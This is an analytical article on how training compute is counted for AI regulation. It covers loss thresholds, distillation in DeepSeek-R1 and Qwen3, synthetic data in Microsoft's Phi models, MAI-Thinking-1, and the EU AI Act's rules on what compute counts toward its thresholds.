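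Comparing losses across companies requires measuring them on the same text. Pachocki names this as another challenge, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily. That seems right for current models. For GPT-4, OpenAI would also have to run the old base model on the new text, because nobody else has that model.

### How a developer could distort the result

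Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how to cheat on loss. A model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable, but it assigns zero probability to any token containing Z, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but subtler cases are harder to judge, such as an unusual tokenizer, or training a model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities.

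They consider a company that wants to stay on the permitted side of a loss limit. A company that wants a high compute threshold has an easier option. It can tune its small models badly and report the disappointing losses, so that the regulator overestimates the compute needed to reach GPT-4's loss. This would be hard to prove, since badly tuned runs are fairly common in honest research. Asking several developers would help, because the regulator needs only the lowest credible estimate, which one company can't raise by doing poorly on purpose.

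A loss limit could also hide progress in efficiency. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit prevented them from using those methods on their best models. The compute needed to match GPT-4 would continue to fall, and anyone who looked only at released models might not notice, but regular reports on small training runs would reveal the decline.

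### Data the companies keep to themselves

Both companies were reluctant to publish these figures. Pachocki writes that the losses give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a similar reason for disclosing the 10^26 figure and acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in doing so. He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their figures. If he is right, a threshold based on another company's data would be too high for Anthropic's methods.

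A regulator with legal powers could require the data in confidence, which would remove most of the competitive harm to developers. METR's recent work inside Anthropic shows how much an outside evaluator's access can depend on the terms. METR estimated that by October the company's AI research was moving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). But *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let METR examine how it divides compute between capabilities and safety research. METR also had to leave Anthropic's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms out of the public report. That assessment is probably close to what a regulator would need to update a compute threshold.

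The regulator would also have to find out what went into the training text. Nesov speculates that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by continuing to pretrain an older model with help from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the compute figure for Opus 4.8 would measure assisted rather than independent reproduction.

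## DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3: what distillation leaves out of the count

A developer needs less compute if it can train its model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. In 2025 two Chinese developers published experiments that come close to measuring the difference. DeepSeek found that a model with 32 billion parameters scored much higher after training on answers from its reasoning model R1 than after reinforcement learning applied directly. Alibaba found that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the chip time. But both savings apply only to the last stage of training, which used little of the total compute at the time. The estimated saving from distillation can be small or enormous, depending mostly on how one counts the compute used to train the teacher and the model the student started from.

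### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pretraining, a model is trained only on which token came next in the text. If the text reads "The soup was too hot", training raises the probability of "hot" and lowers that of every other token. A teacher model provides more information because it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 150,000 in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The student learns to match all of these probabilities.

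The usual measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence, which is a sum over all possible next tokens:

mismatch = sum of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "hot" 60%, "salty" 30% and "cold" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 20% and 40%. The mismatch is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23

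Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring this number toward zero, which it reaches when the two sets of probabilities are the same. From one sentence, the student learns that soup is often too salty and seldom too cold. This saves compute because the student would otherwise need many sentences about soup to learn the same thing.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT, is the simplest historical case. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) used distillation during pretraining. They trained the student simultaneously to predict text, match BERT's probabilities, and keep its internal representations close to BERT's. The student was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, and kept 97% of its language understanding.

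Epoch AI's compute figure of 3% suggests a 33-fold saving, but this probably overstates the teacher's contribution. The last few percent of a score often take a large part of the training. AlexNet, for example, came within 0.3 points of its target accuracy after about two-thirds of its run. A fair comparison would include a model of DistilBERT's size trained to the same 97% without a teacher.

The 3% also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. BERT has to process every token the student trains on, which takes about two operations per parameter, while training the student takes about six. Since the student has 0.6 times as many parameters, the teacher adds 2 / (6 × 0.6), or 56%, to the student's compute. If training the original BERT took 100 units and training the student took 3, running the teacher took about another 1.7.

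### Learning from sampled answers

Distillation can also work from ordinary text. The developer

1. gives the teacher a large set of questions and samples several answers to each,
2. throws out the wrong answers, for instance by comparing them with known solutions or running the code,
3. trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as in pretraining.

Training on the teacher's answers gives the student less information per token than training on its full set of probabilities. But it works with any model that answers questions, including one that its developer only sells access to. Matching probabilities usually requires the teacher's weights.

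A third version combines the two. The student generates an answer, the teacher assigns probabilities at each step, and the student learns to match them. This corrects the kinds of mistakes the student actually makes. It also takes little compute from the teacher, which only scores the answer instead of generating one. Researchers call this on-policy distillation, and they call training on the teacher's own answers off-policy distillation. Alibaba used off-policy and then on-policy distillation for the small Qwen3 models, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for the small models in Alibaba's later vision-language series.

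### A 32-billion-parameter model with and without R1

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek then made six smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were solutions to reasoning problems that DeepSeek had filtered for correctness. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.

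DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without the teacher. Starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, it ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than 5 million answers. The distilled model started from the same base but was fine-tuned only on the 800,000 examples.

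| Test | Reinforcement learning | Trained on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and the student went through them two or three times. At two and a half passes, the fine-tuning took

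6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × 2.5 ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP

DeepSeek gives no FLOP count for the reinforcement learning. If the answers generated during reinforcement learning were about as long as the distillation examples, generating them and training on them took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is more than three times the compute used for distillation, and the resulting model scored 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled one.

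We can't infer from this how much compute the student would have needed to reach 72.6% on its own, because it never got there. Guo and colleagues suspect that a small model might never reach it by this method. In their early experiments, reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. Their distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%.

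A developer without a teacher isn't limited to small models, however. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero, which went straight from DeepSeek-V3-Base to reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate. It scored 77.9% on AIME and beat the distilled 32-billion-parameter model on every test in the table except LiveCodeBench. Its base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

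The reinforcement learning used 101,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 40% utilization, that adds 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If Alibaba trained its 32-billion-parameter base model on the same 18 trillion tokens as Qwen2.5-72B, the distilled model's total is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

So training the distilled model from scratch took almost the same amount of compute as training the model without a teacher, though the distilled model is far smaller and easier to run. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the base models come from different companies and only DeepSeek's is a mixture-of-experts model. A distilled mixture-of-experts student, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, could save a good deal of compute.

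### A tenth of the chip time

Alibaba's experiment is better controlled. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) took two copies of the same version of their 8-billion-parameter model and trained them further using only mathematics and code questions, one with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
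|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning took about 1,400 GPU-hours per point gained, about 15 times as many as distillation, which took about 90. The distillation figure presumably excludes training the teacher but includes running it, since the teacher has to score the student's answers during training.

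More reinforcement learning might not have closed the gap. Yang and colleagues also measured the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, this stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning but rose to 93.3% after distillation. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while distillation also helped it solve some that it couldn't before.

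Even the copy trained by reinforcement learning had learned from the teacher's answers, because both copies started from a model that had already gone through off-policy distillation. A developer with no teacher would have started from a lower score and probably needed more than 17,920 hours.

The saving is also small next to pretraining. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.2 million hours on an H100 at 40% utilization. If Alibaba's chips were comparable, distillation saved about 16,000 hours, a little over 1% of that, which a regulator looking at total training compute would hardly notice.

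That share should grow as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took half of the total compute and distillation replaced it with a tenth as much, the total would fall by 45%. The gap between assisted and independent reproduction will therefore probably be wider for the reasoning models of 2026 than for those of early 2025.

### Scher's check, before and after distillation

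These details matter for Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with an eleventh of the training compute, which Scher took as a sign that his fast rates were reasonable. But Yang and colleagues list Qwen3-30B-A3B among the six models they distilled, with Qwen3-32B or the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher, so the saving counts as assisted reproduction.

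But distillation came after pretraining, and Alibaba also published the models' scores from before distillation. The first row of the table averages the base models' scores on the 15 tests Alibaba ran on them.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, average of 15 tests | 70.2 | 69.5 | – |
| Finished model, GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 54.8 | 65.8 |
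| Finished model, AIME 2024 | 18.9 | 32.8 | 80.4 |
| Finished model, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 29.8 | 62.6 |

The two base models are nearly equal, although the older one is ahead on ten of the 15 tests. Most of the elevenfold saving was therefore achieved before any distillation from the larger Qwen3 models. The later distillation and reasoning help explain why the newer model then beat the older one so clearly.

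Even so, the base model isn't independent of the older Qwen2.5 family it matched, because its pretraining text included trillions of tokens that Qwen2.5 models had generated. Scher's check is still a valid measure of assisted catch-up, but it doesn't measure how much compute a developer starting from human-written text would have needed.

Pretraining the teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters, took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding all of that to the student's 7.8 × 10^23 reduces the saving over Qwen2.5-72B from a factor of 11 to 1.6, and the yearly rate from 46× to 2×. Judging by the base-model scores, this seems to count too much of the teacher's compute, since the student needed the teacher only for the final stage.

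### Three ways to count

Epoch AI divides the compute behind a distilled model into the student's training, the teacher's generation of outputs, and the teacher's training. An estimate can include only the student's training, add the generation of outputs, or also add some share of the teacher's training.

DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model works as an example because most of the inputs are public. The model's pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and its fine-tuning 2.1 × 10^21.

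Generating 4.3 billion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter per token, takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP. This is a minimum, because DeepSeek sampled several answers per question and kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 H800-hours to make the dataset, which would be 7 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilization. The true figure is probably between the two, because chips tend to run well below 40% utilization when generating text.

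Training the teacher took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3-Base and, assuming the same utilization, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero and R1. The total is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What counts | Student trained from scratch | Student starts from a downloaded base model |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Student and teacher's answers | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 to 9.2 × 10^21 FLOP |
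| Both, plus a sixth of the teacher's training | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Both, plus all of the teacher's training | 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

For a student trained from scratch, the choice of counting rule changes the total by at most a factor of two. It matters much more for a developer who starts from a downloaded base model, as DeepSeek did. The new training then takes about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, and counting all of the teacher's training raises the total more than 1,600-fold.

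Each student's one-sixth share of R1's training compute reflects the six students that DeepSeek trained on the same data, but any share is arbitrary. R1 also answers questions for the public, so dividing its training compute by use would assign almost none of it to each student. Assigning the full amount to every student would count the same training run six times.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting teacher models, as the European Commission did in draft guidelines, but would exclude open resources. That seems to exempt a teacher like R1, whose weights anyone can download. If the teacher is closed, the student's developer usually lacks the information needed to estimate its compute. A customer who buys answers from OpenAI knows how many tokens they received, but not how many active parameters the model used to generate them or how much compute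 went into training it.

### Which count answers which question

Scher counts distilled models because teacher models exist and developers will use them. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because the compute for the final training run doesn't include the teacher's. The conflict is limited because the two approaches suit different decisions.

A regulator may want a threshold to cover every new model as capable as GPT-4. Followers can already download models better than GPT-4 and learn from them, so a threshold based on independent reproduction would miss many of their models. This regulator needs Scher's version, which counts only the student's compute. That is also the easiest figure for a developer to work out before a run starts.

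A government deciding whether a company may release a model with a dangerous new ability wants to know how soon others could develop that ability on their own. The independent figure is the right one for this decision, and excluding distilled models is a step toward it. The assisted figure could mislead the government into thinking that others will soon have the ability anyway, when they lack a teacher model and the release would give them one.

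A third purpose is to judge whether a country or company without access to outside models has enough chips to go from raw text to a small, capable model. Here it makes sense to count the teacher's training too. The country or company has to train the teacher only once, no matter how many students it distills from it.

### Undisclosed teachers

A developer can use a closed model as a teacher cheaply and without disclosing it. DeepSeek's whole dataset was 4.3 billion tokens, which would cost $43,000 to buy from a closed model at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Closed developers often hide their models' full reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training, but a buyer could still learn a lot from the final solutions.

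OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs soon after R1 came out. Guo and colleagues write that they pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. But they acknowledge that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly.

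Any developer who collects recent web text will get some of this help, even unintentionally, because that text includes AI-written answers. To measure independent reproduction, a regulator would have to use text from before chatbots became common, or filter newer text and accept that some AI-written answers would get through.

DeepSeek also ran an experiment that bears on how much its reasoning results depended on OpenAI's models. It started with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, a month later, so Qwen's training data couldn't have included o1's answers. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce some reasoning ability without examples from o1, although this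 score is far below R1's, and the base model may have learned from other AI-written text.

It is harder to say how much Chinese developers in general depend on closed American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether Chinese companies can make up for their shortage of compute through distillation and talent. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A company that stays fairly close to the frontier with so much less compute must be getting help, but that help could include published methods and openly available models as well as closed ones.

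The two best-documented cases of distillation involve Chinese teacher models. Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models from its own larger ones, and DeepSeek distilled smaller models from R1. If American companies with closed models cut off all unauthorized use of them, Alibaba and DeepSeek could still distill this way. They might find it harder to train a stronger next teacher, but it isn't clear from public data how much harder.

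## The Phi models: what synthetic data leaves out of the count

A stronger model can also help before training starts, by writing or selecting the text that a new model learns from. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known example. The first, phi-1, beat a much larger programming model on a standard test after training with less than 1% as much compute. But generating phi-1's textbooks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 probably took about as much compute as training phi-1 did. AI-written text and AI filters have since become so common that it is hard to say what training a model without help from other models would mean.

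### Textbooks written by GPT-3.5

Most public code is a poor teacher, according to Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, because much of it is boilerplate or depends on files the reader can't see. They built phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python functions, from better material:

- About 6 billion tokens of public code. GPT-4 rated some 100,000 files for educational value, and a small classifier learned to predict its ratings for the rest.
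- Less than 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, which GPT-3.5 wrote.
- Less than 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also by GPT-3.5.

Phi-1 was trained on the code and textbooks for about eight passes, or 51 billion tokens in total, and then on the exercises. It solved 50.6% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. GPT-3.5 itself solved 47%. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 33.6% after training on a trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D formula, training StarCoder took 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP and training phi-1 took 4.0 × 10^20, about 230 times less.

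The exercises made the biggest difference. In a version with 350 million parameters, filtering the code raised the score from 12% to 18%, the textbooks to 20%, and the exercises to 45%.

### From phi-1 to the model of 2026

Phi-4, released in December 2024, is a general model with 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja et al., 2024) states that 40% of its training tokens were synthetic and another 15% were web pages that a model had rewritten. The teacher was GPT-4o, and Phi-4 beat it on graduate-level science questions, 56.1% to 50.6%. A student can outperform its teacher this way because Microsoft filtered the teacher's output, for example by running code against tests and using majority votes among several answers to find the most likely one.

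The latest Phi model with a published recipe came out in March 2026. In *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained a reasoning version of phi-4 to work with images. Where a public dataset had good questions but wrong answers, they used GPT-4o and o4-mini to write new answers.

| | phi-1 | phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning-vision |
|---|---|---|---|
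| Parameters | 1.3 billion | 14 billion | 15 billion |
| Training tokens | 51 billion | about 10 trillion | 0.2 trillion more |
| Compute | 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP more |
| Chip time | 770 A100-hours | about 580,000 H100-hours | about 13,000 H100-hours more |
| Example score | HumanEval 50.6% | MMLU 84.8% | MathVista 75.2% |

The chip times for the two later models are estimates that assume 40% utilization. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, which is about twice the size, scored 83.8% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures.

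Aneja and colleagues stress that they used only 200 billion tokens, compared with more than a trillion for rival image models. They put phi-4's own training data at 400 billion unique tokens, about the size of its synthetic datasets alone. Training phi-4 took about 47 times as much compute as adding the images.

### High scores and weak spots

Critics usually say the Phi models do better on benchmarks than in use, because training on text written like exam questions prepares them for benchmarks. Gunasekar and colleagues took this concern seriously and checked which HumanEval problems had a close match among phi-1's training exercises.

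| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1, retrained without the closest matches | StarCoder, with a helpful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |

The phi-1 researchers answer that the model keeps its lead even without these exercises. After they removed 40% of the exercises, including some that only vaguely resembled a test problem, phi-1 still scored 45.1% overall, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder. They also had a separate team write 50 unusual problems and used GPT-4 to grade the models' solutions. Phi-1 got 52% and StarCoder 51%, which the researchers count as the same ranking as before.

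That last result also seems to support the critics, since phi-1's 17-point lead on HumanEval shrank to one point on new problems, although the grading was different. Phi-1 is probably about as good as StarCoder at unfamiliar problems of this kind. Matching StarCoder with 1/230 of the compute is still remarkable, but the comparison covers only short Python functions. Gunasekar and colleagues say phi-1 gets much worse when the request contains grammatical mistakes.

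Microsoft tested phi-4 on the American AMC mathematics contests of November 2024, held after it had collected all the training data. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, so it hadn't simply memorized old problems. But it scored only 3.0% on SimpleQA, a test of facts, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4o. It also followed instructions less well than Alibaba's model of the same size, scoring 63.0% against 78.7%.

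Synthetic text seems to be part of the cause. Microsoft trained a trial model only on synthetic text, and it scored 12 points higher than the previous Phi model on HumanEval but 15 points lower on trivia questions. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore depends heavily on the test. On MMLU, phi-4 came within two points of GPT-4 with a twenty-fifth of the compute, but it would probably have fallen far short on a test of facts.

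### The compute that goes into writing

A model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, and about the same for each token it reads. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. If that is right, writing phi-1's textbooks and exercises took at most

2 × 175 billion × 1.18 billion ≈ 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP

which is as much as the student's own training. Counting it would double phi-1's total and still leave it at about a hundredth of StarCoder's.

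OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so any figure for phi-4 needs an assumption. With 100 billion active parameters, writing phi-4's 580 billion unique tokens of synthetic and rewritten text took

2 × 100 billion × 580 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

or 14% of phi-4's training. (Abdin and colleagues also give a total of about 400 billion synthetic tokens, which would lower this by a third.)

Since training takes six operations per parameter and writing takes two, generation outweighs training when

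generator's parameters × tokens written > 3 × student's parameters × tokens seen

For phi-4 the right side is 4.2 × 10^23, so a generator with 100 billion parameters would have to write 4.2 trillion tokens, or about seven for each one Microsoft kept. That ratio is plausible. If the generator writes four answers to every question, a grader of the same size reads all four, and Microsoft keeps one, then the models process eight tokens for each one kept. Abdin and colleagues don't say how much they threw away, but they describe having a model criticize and revise drafts, and dropping questions whose answers all agreed or all differed.

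| Case | Compute for writing and grading | Compared with the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1, nothing rejected | 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP | about equal |
| phi-4, nothing rejected | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 14% |
| phi-4, one answer in four kept, all graded | 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 110% |
| phi-4, nothing rejected, no text repeated | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 130% |

The last row shows how much reusing synthetic text reduced the amount that had to be generated for phi-4. The model was trained on each rewritten web page about five times and on its other synthetic text about 14 times. If every pass had used new text, the generator would have had to write 5.5 trillion tokens.

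Graders that only help select web pages take far less compute. Microsoft trained phi-4's web filters on about a million ratings by a language model. At 1,000 tokens a page, our hypothetical generator could produce those ratings with 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02% of phi-4's training compute. The ratings still influenced which web pages phi-4 was trained on, so even a count that includes all of the grader's compute can leave out nearly all of its influence.

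An outsider can't replace these assumptions with facts. Microsoft (2025) mentions synthetic "textbook-like" data in its public summary of phi-4's training data, but gives the total amount of text only as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens.

### Is most progress data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters have called algorithmic progress in recent years. The Phi models are one of his examples. Another is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled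 it for one exam since birth. He also cites spending on training data, noting that two companies that sell it, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had about $1 billion in revenue.

Qwen3's dataset was also much bigger, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence and proposes testing this by training an old and a new architecture, each on old and new data, all with the same compute.

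Patel and Han's experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes close to this, though it didn't test synthetic data. It found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes, which supports Millidge's view. The two warn that data quality may matter less in large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. Strict filtering may even hurt large models, because it leaves so little text that they have to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han also think the main value of newer recipes was to make very large runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

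*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes a comparison of LSTMs and transformers that attributes most of the gains in pretraining to a few design changes. This result and Millidge's claim can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The experiments trained both designs on the same text, so they couldn't have detected a gain from better data. Much of the measured gain also came from the switch to transformers, years before the period Millidge is writing about.

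Ho, writing for Epoch AI, finds Millidge's case plausible and considers synthetic data and distillation its strongest part. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho has doubts because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. But developers rarely disclose using either one, which weakens this objection.

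For independent reproduction, the kind of improvement in data matters more than the total improvement. A developer working alone can extract web text more cleanly and remove duplicates, but can't use GPT-4o to generate textbooks. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain came mostly from selecting better text from the same web archive, which suggests that a developer who avoids synthetic text can still get much of the benefit, at least in small models.

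### A model without a teacher, almost

In June 2026 another part of Microsoft published the closest thing to an independent run at large scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose pretraining used no text that its developers had generated with language models. They also tried to remove AI-written pages from what they collected, and did not distill from other companies' models. The model has 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning:

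6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of GPT-4's compute. The model solved 97.0% of the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, whereas GPT-4o, which came out after GPT-4, solved only 9.3% of the previous year's. Reinforcement learning added to the total, but even if it took as much compute as everything before it, the sum would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, still less than GPT-4's. The compute needed to match GPT-4 must be well below that, since this model is so much better. Microsoft AI also trained it on far more text per parameter than is efficient, to make it cheaper to run.

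Even this model's training relied partly on other language models. Kili Technology's *Data Story*, an analysis by a company that sells data labeling, points out that the web pages run up to September 2025 and that Microsoft AI gives no accuracy figure for its detector of AI-written text. More than half the training tokens were code, and the public code runs up to June 2025, when many programmers already used AI assistants. Alibaba's Qwen models helped find duplicates and judged the quality of the code. Language models also made some of the software problems and practice environments used in reinforcement learning.

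Whether MAI-Thinking-1 counts as independent depends on the definition. It passes if the rule only forbids deliberately training on another model's answers. If the rule forbids all AI-written text, nobody can tell whether it passes, because recent web text contains some. If the rule also forbids AI filters, the model fails. Banning every automatic filter would be too strict, because it would exclude GPT-3, whose web text OpenAI cleaned with a classifier in 2020. A better rule would forbid only filters that learned from a model as good as the reference.

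### A test without AI-made data

A clean test for GPT-4 would need

- web pages, books and code from archives dated before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which excludes its answers and GPT-4's,
- filters that learned from human ratings, or from small models trained on the same old text,
- fine-tuning examples by people, and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer,
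- test questions that are newer than all of this, including some on plain facts.

The developer could train the clean model with any method known today. It should also train a second model with the same compute and methods, but on the best current data, including synthetic text. Repeating both runs at a few sizes would show how much more compute the clean model needs to reach the same score. That difference is the share of the reduction in compute that comes from synthetic data.

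A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 69,000 H100-hours, or about $140,000 at $2 an hour, so a pair of runs would cost less than $300,000. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, each run would need about 0.6 trillion tokens. Enough old text exists for that, since DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022.

No public study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this at such a scale. Microsoft's trials for phi-4 compared data mixtures at equal compute. A mixture weighted toward synthetic text scored about three points higher on average, but about six points lower on trivia, than an even split between synthetic text, rewritten pages and web pages. But every mixture contained synthetic text, so the trials don't show how a model would do without it.

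Patel and Han came closer when they trained the 2025 recipe on a recreation of GPT-2's dataset, which consists of web pages from before chatbots. But their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, and the recreation has only about 9 billion tokens, so a run of 10^23 FLOP would have to go through it about 64 times.

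## EU and US rules: how training compute is counted and thresholds revised

A developer close to a legal threshold has to decide whether help from other models counts toward its training compute. EU rules require developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the teacher model that generated it. The total is close to the compute needed for assisted reproduction plus the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. EU law also provides for changing the threshold as algorithms improve, but it doesn't require anyone to measure the improvement first.

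### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act requires providers of all general-purpose AI models to meet certain duties, such as documenting their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it decides which models are general-purpose and which have systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

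The lower threshold is 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

The upper threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a consolidated text of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities". A provider can contest this with benchmark results or scaling analyses, but has the burden of proof and must comply in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A very efficient model could therefore still be designated, but only if the Commission or the panel notices it.

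The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission expects this level to change as models improve, so EU law is not meant to keep covering every model as good as GPT-4.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is tied to. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls tenfold a year, a threshold tied to GPT-4's capability has to fall 100-fold in two years. A threshold tied to the largest training runs, whose compute grows fourfold a year, would rise 16-fold over the same period.

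In practice, a fixed target would also remove the EU's distinction between general-purpose models and those with systemic risk. Released models suggest that assisted reproduction of GPT-4's benchmark score takes at most about 10^23 FLOP, which is already the Commission's lower threshold, the one for general-purpose models. A systemic-risk threshold at that level would cover nearly all of them. The Commission's reading avoids this problem, but a dangerous capability doesn't become safe just because better models exist.

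### What the EU counts

Recital 111 of the AI Act lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as parts of a model's cumulative training compute. The Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Compute used for | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
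| Writing private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Research that only teaches people how to train better | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |

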